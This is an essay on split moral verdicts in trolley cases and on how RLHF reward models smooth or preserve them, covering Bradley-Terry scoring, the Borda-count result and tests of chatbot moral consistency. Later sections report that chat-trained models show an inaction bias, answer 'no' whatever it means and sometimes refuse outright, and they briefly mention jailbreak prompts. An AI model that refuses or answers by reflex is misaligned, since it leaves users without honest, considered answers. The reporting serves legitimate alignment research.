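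Kamm (1998), in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, disputes Unger's use of cases with several options. Her principle of contextual interaction suggests one reply, that adding an option may change the moral status of the others, so people might be right to approve of an act in one case and condemn it in the other. Kamm has defended one such principle, secondary permissibility. Suppose you may turn a trolley onto a man, killing him, but you could instead push him in front of it, which would stop it and only break his leg. Pushing him would be wrong if he were otherwise safe, but it becomes permissible because you would otherwise kill him, which is worse for him. This is convincing, but it does not cover Unger's skater, who is safe unless you choose him. Defending both verdicts on the skater would require a principle on which danger to other people can make it permissible to kill him.

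Kamm doubts that her opponents on the duty to give believe their own conclusion that withholding $1,000 is as bad as killing. A philosopher who says he does not give because he is "weak" would hardly offer that excuse if he had killed someone for $1,000. Kamm makes a good point about what these philosophers feel, but Unger discusses Thomas Jefferson, who disapproved of slavery for many years and kept slaves until he died. Jefferson's failure to live by his belief did not make the belief false, and he could live with that failure more easily because everyone around him behaved the same way.

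### The argument from an irrelevant cause

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that something unrelated to its truth causes it. Applied to the footbridge, it runs as follows:

1. People condemn pushing the man largely because it involves personal force.
2. Whether a killing involves personal force does not matter morally.
3. A verdict that depends largely on something morally irrelevant deserves little weight.
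4. So the verdict that pushing is wrong deserves little weight.

In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski attribute a cautious version of this to Joshua Greene, who holds that such verdicts are "at least somewhat unreliable". Singer had made a similar argument in 2005. He could see no moral importance in whether someone kills by a method available a million years ago or by one invented in the last two hundred years.

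The experiments by Greene and colleagues support the first premise for only part of the split. In the boxcar ratings from Cushman's team, replacing the push with a lever closed about two thirds of the gap between pushing and turning, so about a third remains even if we discount the push completely. Personal force also seemed to matter only when the agent used the victim as a means. A defender of the verdict can therefore agree that personal force doesn't matter in itself, and still object to using it to make a man serve as a means. The second premise has to hold for this combination of force and use, where it is less obvious.

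Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, presents a dilemma for attempts to discredit such verdicts with brain research. If the objection is that the verdicts come from emotion or evolution, it is fallacious, because true beliefs can come from either. If the objection is that they respond to something morally irrelevant, it relies on a moral intuition about what is irrelevant, and the brain scans contribute nothing.

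Berker seems right about the scans, but experiments on people's verdicts still support the first premise. Nobody could have established it by reflection alone, since some people deny that contact matters even though it affects their ratings. Greene accepts that science cannot replace moral argument. He wants philosophers to consider what psychology reveals about their judgements when they weigh verdicts against principles, which he calls "double-wide reflective equilibrium". The second premise relies on an intuition, but that is no special weakness, because the other side relies on one too. The question is whether the intuition about personal force or the one about the footbridge deserves more confidence.

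Even a successful debunking argument only removes evidence. Suppose people condemn 90% of wrong acts and 30% of permissible ones. If we start with even odds, learning that people condemn an act raises the probability that it is wrong to 75%. Now suppose that, among acts involving personal force, people condemn 95% of the wrong ones and 75% of the permissible ones. Their condemnation then raises the probability only to about 56%. However bad people are at judging such acts, discounting their verdict can only return us to even odds. Anyone who wants to conclude that pushing is permissible needs a further argument, such as that five deaths are worse than one.

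The same kind of argument can also target the verdict on the switch. When Thomson gave up her view that the bystander may turn the trolley, she suspected that people had accepted it because they are too impressed by how little it takes to turn a trolley, compared with the more drastic assault of pushing someone. If she is right, the mild means distort the verdict on the switch, and people who condemn the push see the killing more clearly. Experiments that vary the order of the cases fit this to some extent, because the verdict on the switch moves more than the verdict on the push. But the less stable verdict is not necessarily the mistaken one. To decide between the two debunking arguments, we would have to know whether a violent method makes people overrate the wrong or a gentle one makes them overlook it.

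### Intuition as a learned skill

Debunking arguments look weaker if intuition is a form of expertise. Railton (2014) argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* that emotions are part of a learning system that constantly adjusts its expectations to experience. A good driver slows down before she can say what worried her, and moral intuition might likewise draw on knowledge that a person cannot put into words. James Woodward and John Allman similarly argue in *Moral intuition: Its neural substrates and normative significance* (2007) that moral intuition uses the same abilities people use to read each other's feelings and intentions, and that experience can train it to handle more factors at once than deliberate reasoning can.

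On this view, personal force could be a useful sign even if it doesn't matter in itself. People who shove others usually mean them harm, and shoving somebody off a high place rarely saves anyone. Someone who has absorbed this has good reason to recoil from such a push in ordinary life.

Skills depend on practice, though, and on finding out when one was wrong. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, compares the mind to a camera whose automatic settings work well for familiar scenes and less well for unusual ones. Using a bystander to stop a trolley is an unusual case that nobody has practised. Greene concludes that for unfamiliar problems we should rely more on deliberate reasoning, which he thinks favours certain forms of consequentialism. But deliberate reasoning also needs a starting point, such as the principle of saving the most lives, and people have not learned from practice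 to trust that principle in trolley cases either.

The quality of feedback matters as well as the amount. Slaveholders had long experience of slavery, but they were corrected mainly by other slaveholders, and the people who suffered from their mistakes had no power to object. Feedback is also poor in the Envelope. Someone who walks past a drowning child will see the result and hear about it from others, but someone who throws away a letter never learns which child died. If moral intuition is a skill, people have had much better training for the pond than for the envelope, so this defence of intuition gives some support to Unger's view of the two cases.

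Part of what people have learned may concern other people's characters. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, found in five studies that people preferred partners who refused to sacrifice one person to save several, saw them as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in games played for money. Railton's students reacted similarly to a roommate who would beckon a man to his death.

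This is good evidence that pushing reveals something about the person who does it. Most people would be wary of someone who could throw a stranger off a bridge after briefly counting the lives saved, and they would probably be right, because someone who can kill so easily may also kill for worse reasons. But an untrustworthy person can do the right thing. A surgeon who feels nothing when he amputates a friend's leg may be alarming to be around, even if the amputation was necessary.

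Trust may even help to debunk the verdict, because if people who condemn the push find it easier to make friends and business partners, they have an incentive to condemn it whether or not it is wrong. For trust to be a reason against the act, we would need another premise, such as that an act is wrong if people could not trust each other in a society that allowed it. That premise has some force for footbridges, since nobody would want to stand near the railing if strangers might calculate whether to push them. But it supports a public rule against pushing. Someone who pushed the man in secret and was never found out would not damage anyone's trust, and philosophers disagree about whether such an act is wrong just because a good rule forbids it.

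### What the difference means to the victim

One test of any distinction, drawn from Joe Carlsmith's objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, is whether the victim has reason to care about it. Personal force does badly on this test, because a man about to die has little reason to care whether somebody's muscles or gravity will start his fall. Conspicuousness does even worse, since a child with a fatal disease loses just as much if nobody notices.

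Being used as a means is harder to judge. The man on the footbridge might feel that the bystander has treated him as a piece of equipment, and he might resent that more than being killed by a diverted trolley. But the five on the track also stand to be harmed, and they would presumably want the bystander to push. If the six people did not yet know their positions, they would all have a reason to allow pushing, because it would raise each person's chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. But the same reasoning would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy person for his organs to save five patients, which most people reject. So either most people are wrong about the surgeon too, or what everyone would want in advance does not settle what people may do to one another.

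Kamm has an answer that does not depend on how victims feel. She asks why, if it is so important that nobody be murdered, we may not murder one person to prevent five murders. She answers that what others may do to a person is one measure of that person's worth. If we were permitted to kill the one, everyone would be the sort of being whom others may use in that way. Forbidding it makes everyone more inviolable, including the five who die as a result.

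Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability also makes everyone less "saveable", because others may do less to rescue them, and being worth saving is a mark of worth too. Kamm replied that how many people one may kill to save a large group is a poor measure of each member's worth. Someone might sacrifice a valuable jug to save a houseful of knick-knacks without thinking highly of any one of them. A better measure, on her view, is how much loss, short of death, one may impose on someone else to save a single person. This seems a fair reply about how to measure an individual's worth, but it does not explain why a status that leads to more deaths is the better one to have. A person tied to the track might reasonably prefer to be a little less inviolable and more likely to live.

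### A relevant difference without a rule

Moral particularists reject an assumption that everyone so far has shared, that a difference worth caring about will fit some general principle, even if it takes Kamm's patience to find it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. If you borrow a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to her. But if you then learn that she stole it from a library, you may have no reason to return it to her. One could add "unless it was stolen" to the rule that you should return what you borrow, but particularists doubt that a list of exceptions would ever be complete.

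Particularism goes further than contextual interaction. Kamm thinks that principles govern how a feature's effect depends on its context, while a particularist thinks there may be no such principles. On the particularist view, using a man's body may make the push wrong on the footbridge without making it wrong to turn the trolley in Thomson's loop case. Railton's case of the man pushed into a suicide bomber would not be a problem for this view either. If a principle failed to predict verdicts in new cases, that would count against the principle but not necessarily against any of the verdicts.

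But a prejudiced employer who turns down all the women in a hiring round, and cannot give a rule, could also claim to have seen what mattered in each case. Particularists can still require someone to say what makes this act wrong in this case, and to treat cases the same if they are alike in every relevant respect. Researchers could also test whether other people see the same thing by showing a set of cases to people who have different interests at stake and have not discussed them. If these people agreed about each case when no rule could predict their verdicts, they might well be responding to something in the cases. Agreement would not prove them right, as Kamm's worry about Hauser's findings shows, but it would make individual whim and self-interest less likely explanations.

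### Tests that both sides can accept

Preservationists and liberationists share some common ground. Kamm would give up a verdict if its real basis turned out not to matter, and Unger relies on some verdicts himself, including the one about the pond. Neither can object to a test they would have trusted if it had supported their view, so they should agree on what each result would mean before anyone collects the answers.

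Researchers could first ask about the feature separately from the verdict it supports. They would ask people who have never encountered a trolley problem whether it matters if a killer uses his hands or a machine, if the death is a means or a side effect, and how the two factors are combined. Berker's point that judgements of relevance are intuitions would still apply, but neither side would have chosen these intuitions to suit its theory. If most people said that using a victim matters and that the killer's use of muscle does not, even when combined with using a victim, personal force would look like a distortion, and we should discount the condemnation it adds. In the boxcar ratings, that would remove about 1.1 points of the 1.6-point gap between pushing and turning. The remaining half point would still need a justification, which Kamm's principle might provide. If people instead said that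 the combination matters, the debunking argument would lose its second premise.

Unger's method needs a control case in which both sides condemn the final option. Suppose the trolley threatens only one person. You could save him by killing three people, by killing two, or by sending in the skater, who would die and whose fall would break a passer-by's leg. Sending in the skater makes things worse overall, so Unger should reject it as firmly as Kamm. If many people approve of it after reading about the other options, then terrible alternatives can make a bad option look good, and approval in Unger's original case is weak evidence about the footbridge. If people reject it in the control case but approve of it in the original, the fanaticism hypothesis becomes much less plausible, though Kamm could still say that the added options change what is permissible.

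To separate judgments of the act from judgments of the agent, researchers could tell people more about the person who pushes. One group would read that she has risked her own life for strangers, pushed only after looking for any other way, and grieved for the man afterwards. The other group would read the usual version. Both would then say whether the push was permissible and, separately, whether they would trust her. If the first group trusts her more and condemns the push much less, the original verdict was partly about the sort of person who would push. If the first group trusts her more but condemns the push just as often, concern about character does not explain the verdict, and its defenders can set aside the evidence about trust.

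The verdict on the switch should get as much scrutiny as the verdict on the push. The man on the bridge is usually described as large and within arm's reach, while the man on the side track is barely described at all. Researchers could give all six people in both cases a name, a face and a family, and have the one man look up as the bystander reaches for the switch. If people then condemn turning the trolley nearly as often as pushing, they had accepted turning it partly because they overlooked the man on the side track, as Thomson's explanation suggests. If they instead accept pushing nearly as often as turning, they had been overlooking the five. If the gap between the verdicts stays as wide as before, differences in how vividly people picture the victims cannot explain it.

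## Know what a value learner does to split verdicts by default

Few people who train a value learner will wait for philosophers to agree on whether a feature deserves weight. Their data contain split verdicts anyway, and the learner will smooth or preserve each one by default, depending mostly on the information in its inputs.

Most chatbots learn partly from comparisons. People read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A scoring model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Moral verdicts can be put in the same format, as a choice between making a sacrifice and doing nothing. This format loses some information, because someone who thinks that turning the trolley is merely permissible has to answer as though it were better than doing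 nothing.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual scoring method is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each option *a* a score *u*(*a*), and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

The predicted share of people who choose *a* depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2.

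The learner adjusts the scores to make the choices in its data as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing an average penalty, which for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability it predicted for that choice. The penalty is 0.11 if the predicted probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. With two options, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of each option equals the share of people who chose it. If 80% of people choose *a*, the gap between the two options' scores settles at log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

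The formula fits the same gap whether the other 20% of choices come from slips, from people who firmly prefer *b*, or from situations in which everyone prefers *b*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this approach treats the people giving feedback as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one underlying truth. If the inputs do not identify the people or the situations, the learner can only treat the disagreement as noise.

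### One score for the switch and the footbridge

In an invented example, 80% of people approve of sacrificing one person to save five in switch cases, and 30% approve in footbridge cases. The learner's inputs contain only the number of people who live and die, so they are the same in every case. The learner can fit only one difference in value between sacrificing the one and doing nothing.

| Switch cases for each footbridge case | Fitted approval | Score gap | Learner's choice in both cases | Majority it overrules |
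|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 40% | −0.41 | Do nothing | 80% on the switch |
| 1 to 1 | 55% | +0.20 | Sacrifice the one | 70% on the footbridge |
| 4 to 1 | 70% | +0.85 | Sacrifice the one | 70% on the footbridge |

With equal numbers of switch and footbridge cases, the learner would push the man off the bridge. With four switch cases to each footbridge case, it would push him with more confidence, even though people's views of pushing are the same in both rows. The choice flips when switch cases make up 40% of the data, so whoever assembles the cases settles the moral question, probably without knowing it.

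Collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes the learner more confident in the 55% figure, which describes neither case.

Real verdicts can produce the opposite error. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that 65% of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two cases gives 46% approval, so the learner would not turn the trolley, even though most participants judged that appropriate.

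The error also spreads to cases outside the data. The transplant case has the same numbers, so a learner that recommends pushing the man will also recommend killing one patient for his organs. Adding transplant cases to the data may not prevent this. Suppose they make up a tenth of the data and nobody approves of the killing, while the rest are switch cases with 80% approval. The fitted approval is 72% for both cases, so the learner still recommends the killing.

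Later training can turn a narrow margin into near certainty. RLHF raises the odds of high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(*β* × *gap*), where *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to recommend pushing or doing nothing, and the gap is 0.20, as it is with equal data, it will recommend pushing 55% of the time when *β* is 1, 88% when *β* is 10, and 98% when *β* is 20.

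### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what such a learner does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's inputs. In the trolley example, the hidden context is whether the act is a push. It can also be who is answering, what instructions they received or a passing error of judgement.

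Their theorem concerns an ideal learner with unlimited data, which compares every pair of options equally often and can give each option any score. Such a learner ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

Borda count of *a* = average, over all options *b*, of P(*a* over *b*)

This is the option's average chance of winning a comparison, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win. The proof uses the fact that when the penalty is as low as possible, each option's predicted average chance of winning must equal its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the penalty. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted average, so the option that wins more often must have the higher score.

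The Borda count measures how often an option wins and ignores by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point of benefit each, while the other 20% learn how to pay for college and gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points per user on average. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its score is 1.39 below the score for leaving the grant out, and would be the same if the poorer students each gained 5,000 points.

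The same thing can happen when the hidden context is the kind of case being judged. If people mildly favour an act in four cases out of five and find it horrifying in the fifth, a learner that cannot tell the cases apart will recommend it in all of them. Maximising average benefit would avoid this, but a small group with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else.

With more than two options, the Borda count can even overrule the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this example:

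| Option | Value | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| *b* | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| *c* | Always 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Option *a* has the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. Yet *b* gets the highest score, because it beats *c* 90% of the time. If we remove *c*, the worst option on both measures, *a* scores higher than *b*, 0.55 to 0.45.

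Halpern and colleagues warn that chatbots often produce several near-identical versions of one answer. If the list contains three paraphrases of *a* and people have no preference among them, each paraphrase gets a Borda count of 0.54 and *b* gets 0.52, so *a* wins again. A learner's moral ranking can therefore also depend on how many ways a chatbot happened to phrase each option.

People who understand the rule can also exploit it. Suppose the contexts are different people, and 60% of them prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. If that 60% all pretend to prefer *c* to *b*, the Borda count of *b* falls to 0.40 and they get *a*.

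### What more data can and cannot fix

Smoothing is sometimes right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Random variation in a person's answers may come close to meeting this condition, and a learner is right to average it away. A systematic difference between pushing and turning does not meet it.

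Comparisons alone cannot show whether the condition holds. Suppose *a* is always worth 0, and *b* is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest, so *b* is better on average. Now suppose instead that *b* is worth 1 in half of the contexts and −3 in the rest, so *b* is worse on average. In both situations each option wins half the comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the two situations apart, however many it collects.

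Parts of the theorem long predate RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan's team with restating the result for RLHF. Their survey also covers later findings, including that practical learners can do worse than the Borda count. In a real scoring model, the scores cannot all vary independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ge and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of such models, the learner can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. The learner that recommends killing the transplant patient is a crude example of this.

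Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. Many replace the individual votes on each comparison with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Option *a* would then win in the three-option example. But in the trolley example, every switch case would be labeled "sacrifice" and every footbridge case "do nothing". With four switch cases for every footbridge case, the fitted approval would be 80% instead of 70%, so the fit would lose the minority's doubts as well.

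Other researchers have tried to keep the contexts apart. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about sharing out humanitarian aid, has several sets of weights and selects among them using recorded facts about the context. This can only help if someone recorded the relevant fact. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) starts from the point that no single scoring function can capture a population whose members have different ones. One method it proposes avoids the resulting error but learns only from comparisons on which every type of person agrees, so it would also discard the disagreements.

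### When the learner can see the difference

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using real feedback about chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained scoring models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52% of these prompts, and the model trained on harmlessness did so for 4%. The model trained on both halves did so for 25%, although half of its data came from people whose only task was to avoid harm.

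To get this result, the researchers had to hide which standard applied to each request. In the original data, most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models could predict the standard from the request. The researchers therefore relabelled half the data using the language model GPT-3.5.

A language model that reads the full text of the trolley cases is in a similar position. The text includes the word "push", so the model can treat the cases differently. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, described each case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times and asked whether to act. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever every time and never said yes to pushing the man. People in ordinary survey samples also approve of pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, but the gap is much smaller.

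The pooled example shows a risk for learners with sparse inputs, such as a table of facts about each patient or pedestrian. Learners with rich inputs run the opposite risk of preserving splits that they should smooth.

Suppose that 80% of people approve of turning the trolley when they judge that case first, but only 45% approve right after judging the footbridge case, and that the difference is purely an order effect. The learner's inputs include the whole questionnaire, and half the people answered in each order. A learner that ignores the order will estimate approval at 62.5% and turn the trolley. A learner that uses the order will fit both figures, and turn the trolley unless somebody has mentioned a footbridge first. Two users who ask about the trolley would then get opposite advice if one of them had asked about the footbridge a minute earlier.

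Training favours the learner that uses the order because its average penalty is 0.59, compared with 0.66 for the learner that ignores it. In the earlier example with equal data, distinguishing pushes from turns lowers the penalty from 0.69 to 0.56. Both changes look like progress, and the improvements would have been identical if the order effect had been as large as the difference between the cases.

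Hiding the order from the learner would solve the problem here, although hiding the push caused it in the earlier case. Whoever decides which of the two to hide needs to know whether the split is an inconsistency or a distinction people cannot state.

### Language models with split verdicts of their own

Language models show several patterns in tests that look like preserved or exaggerated distortions. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four chatbots with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The chatbots favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite.

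The team then compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. So at least in Llama, the biases seem to have come from chatbot training rather than from imitating human writing. This may be because cautious answers look good to people who rate each answer without seeing the reworded question.

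In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to end its suffering. The first version asks whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

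Across eight models, the share of pairs with "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the small model Gemma 3 12B. Among five other models, it was 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion.

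These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because the researchers kept only scenarios on which AI personas with different ethical theories disagreed. The eight models averaged 30% on those scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, and doing that for the deer would be just as inconsistent.

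Whether answering "no" twice is a mistake is also debatable. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one might refuse both to order the killing and to interfere with it. Lee and colleagues call the pattern a bias, which assumes that the default should not matter, and many philosophers would dispute that. Cheung's team found a tendency to say "no" regardless of what "no" means, which is much easier to condemn.

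Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the pattern by changing the instructions. Asking the eight models to state a moral principle first lowered the average rate from 30% to 21%, and asking them to think step by step lowered it to 14%. In both conditions, an increase in "yes" answers to both questions accounted for about half of the reduction. Asking a model to argue against its first answer raised the rate to 40%.

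Small changes in wording can change models' answers a lot. Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models about both trolley cases in four wordings. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time when the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", but it always said yes when the prompt described the case. On pushing the man, o3-mini went from 2% yes to 71%. Much of that rise came from o3-mini being more willing to answer, since it had refused 86% of the time in the original wording. GPT-4o-mini never said yes when asked whether to push in the described case, but said yes 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was morally permissible. Those answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But GPT-4o-mini also said yes to the lever when Himmelreich reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so it may not have been judging the case at all.

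With the same prompt, GPT-4o's answer to the lever case was yes 30% of the time on one day in March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed something in the systems around the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers can also shift when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

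In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose the worse of two moral violations. They used six sets of examples, covering seven kinds of violation such as disloyalty and unfairness. For each model and set, they checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking, then repeated the test with the two violations in every question in the opposite order. The result changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. That count includes cases where only two neighbouring violations traded places, so it overstates how erratic some of the models are. But in one set, the violation Grok ranked worst in the original order came second from last when the order was reversed. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

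When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. The averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets, so someone who looked only at the average would have made the same mistake as the learner that finds 55% approval of sacrificing one to save five.

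Asking a model to stick to one ethical theory may not make it consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave three fairly small models three versions of each scenario within a single school of ethics, translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The highest figure is weak evidence about models in general, because each comparison used only three answers and the versions raised slightly different moral tensions.

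These inconsistencies can get back into the data. Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, and a scoring model trained on those labels will learn how the labelling model responds to order and wording. People can pass the inconsistencies on too. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-style dilemmas changed users' verdicts by more than the users realised. If developers then collect verdicts from those users, some of the splits in the new data will come from ChatGPT's advice.

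## Have the learner look for what it is missing

A learner whose inputs leave out the push averages over it, but one that is given every detail may also learn to respond to the order of the questions. Before a developer can choose between smoothing out a difference in people's verdicts and preserving it, they need some sign that people are responding to something outside the learner's inputs, and then a guess at what it is. Researchers have built learners that can provide the sign, but the guess usually has to come from somewhere else.

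### Corrections that look irrational

One way of getting the sign comes from robotics. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who can push the arm if she dislikes its path. Such robots normally treat every push as feedback about a feature they already measure, such as the cup's height above the table. If she pushes the arm away from her body and happens to lower it, the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

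The team's robot first estimates how rational the push looks. It assumes that the probability of a push is proportional to e^(−*β* × *cost*), where the cost depends on the path that results and the effort of pushing. If *β* is zero, people push at random. The larger it is, the more reliably they choose the cheapest push that gets them what they want. Earlier methods fixed *β* in advance, but this robot estimates it from each push:

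*β* = *k* / (2*λ* × (*actual effort* − *least effort*))

The least effort is the effort of the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and *λ* is the weight on effort.

Suppose *k* is 7 and *λ* is 1. One person pushes almost straight down with an effort of 10, when an effort of 9.5 would have lowered the cup just as far, so *β* = 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. Another pushes mostly sideways with an effort of 10, when a downward push with an effort of 3 would have lowered the cup just as far, so *β* = 7 / (2 × 7) = 0.5. The second push was a poor way to lower the cup, so the second person was probably trying to do something else.

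To learn which values count as low, the researchers had 12 people each correct a particular feature on purpose. The estimates were close to zero when the robot lacked that feature and higher on average when the robot had it. The robot uses these results to work out how likely it is that its features explain a push, and it learns less from pushes they probably don't explain.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a user study with another 12 participants. The arm held the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others, and the robot lacked the relevant feature in one task of each kind. Estimating *β* made no clear difference to how close the robot came to the desired behaviour when it had the feature, but when it lacked the feature, the robot that estimated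 *β* came closer than one that trusted every push. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better. That makes sense, because it had only avoided learning the wrong lesson and still lacked the feature.

The same sign can appear in moral verdicts. In the earlier example with equal numbers of switch and footbridge cases, a learner given only the number of deaths fitted 55% approval, as though people were answering almost at random. If it were also told which cases involved a push, people would look much more decided, with 80% approving in switch cases and 70% disapproving in footbridge cases.

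If people answered by tossing a coin, their verdicts would look just as irrational, but about half of them would change their answer when they judged the same case again. If only 12% change, something the learner can't see is keeping their answers steady. It could be a feature of the cases or of the people. If the same people approve of turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, the cases are the better place to look.

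### Missed features and false alarms

A learner can fail to notice that a feature is missing if a known feature accompanies it. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a coffee cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. From one starting position, the robot correctly had little confidence in any explanation of their guidance. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, whose distance the robot did measure. Given one of those paths, the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

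A moral learner could make this mistake with the footbridge. If it knows about physical contact but not about using a victim as a means, contact will be enough to explain the verdicts on pushing. Nothing will look wrong until it sees a case where the victim is dropped through a trapdoor instead of pushed. To find the error, the learner needs cases that separate the two features rather than more cases of pushing.

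The method can also signal a missing feature when there is none. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did measure that distance. According to its formula, the best path takes the cup down immediately and then keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy. All 12 demonstrations together were still enough to identify what people wanted. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

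*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) later separated two other causes of a low estimate. It considers a robot that has learned to avoid a laptop in one place and then finds it in another. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, none of the robot's features explains the push. The robot then checks whether an old feature would have explained it if the laptop had not moved. If so, it moves the feature to the new position; otherwise, it asks the person for demonstrations of a new one. Lourenço and colleagues warn that adding a feature after every unexplained correction would make the list grow indefinitely and lead to spurious correlations.

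They tested this only in simulation, and they list handling a wrong model of the human as future work. But the same check makes sense for moral verdicts. A learner that has learned that people object to using a man's body to stop a trolley may later learn that they object to killing a patient for his organs. It should check whether "uses the victim" explains the new verdict before it adds a separate rule about organs.

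Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction might stop and ask, or might ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it may be reasonable when the robot is carrying a cup, but with moral verdicts it amounts to smoothing. A learner trained mostly on switch cases would discard people's objections to pushing because they did not fit.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary scoring ranks options by their Borda count, also proposed a way to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version the range is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the predicted probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

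P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *a*'s mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, people should choose *a* about 92% of the time. If both are 2, they should choose it about 64% of the time. These spreads stand for variation across hidden contexts, so they remain even with unlimited data.

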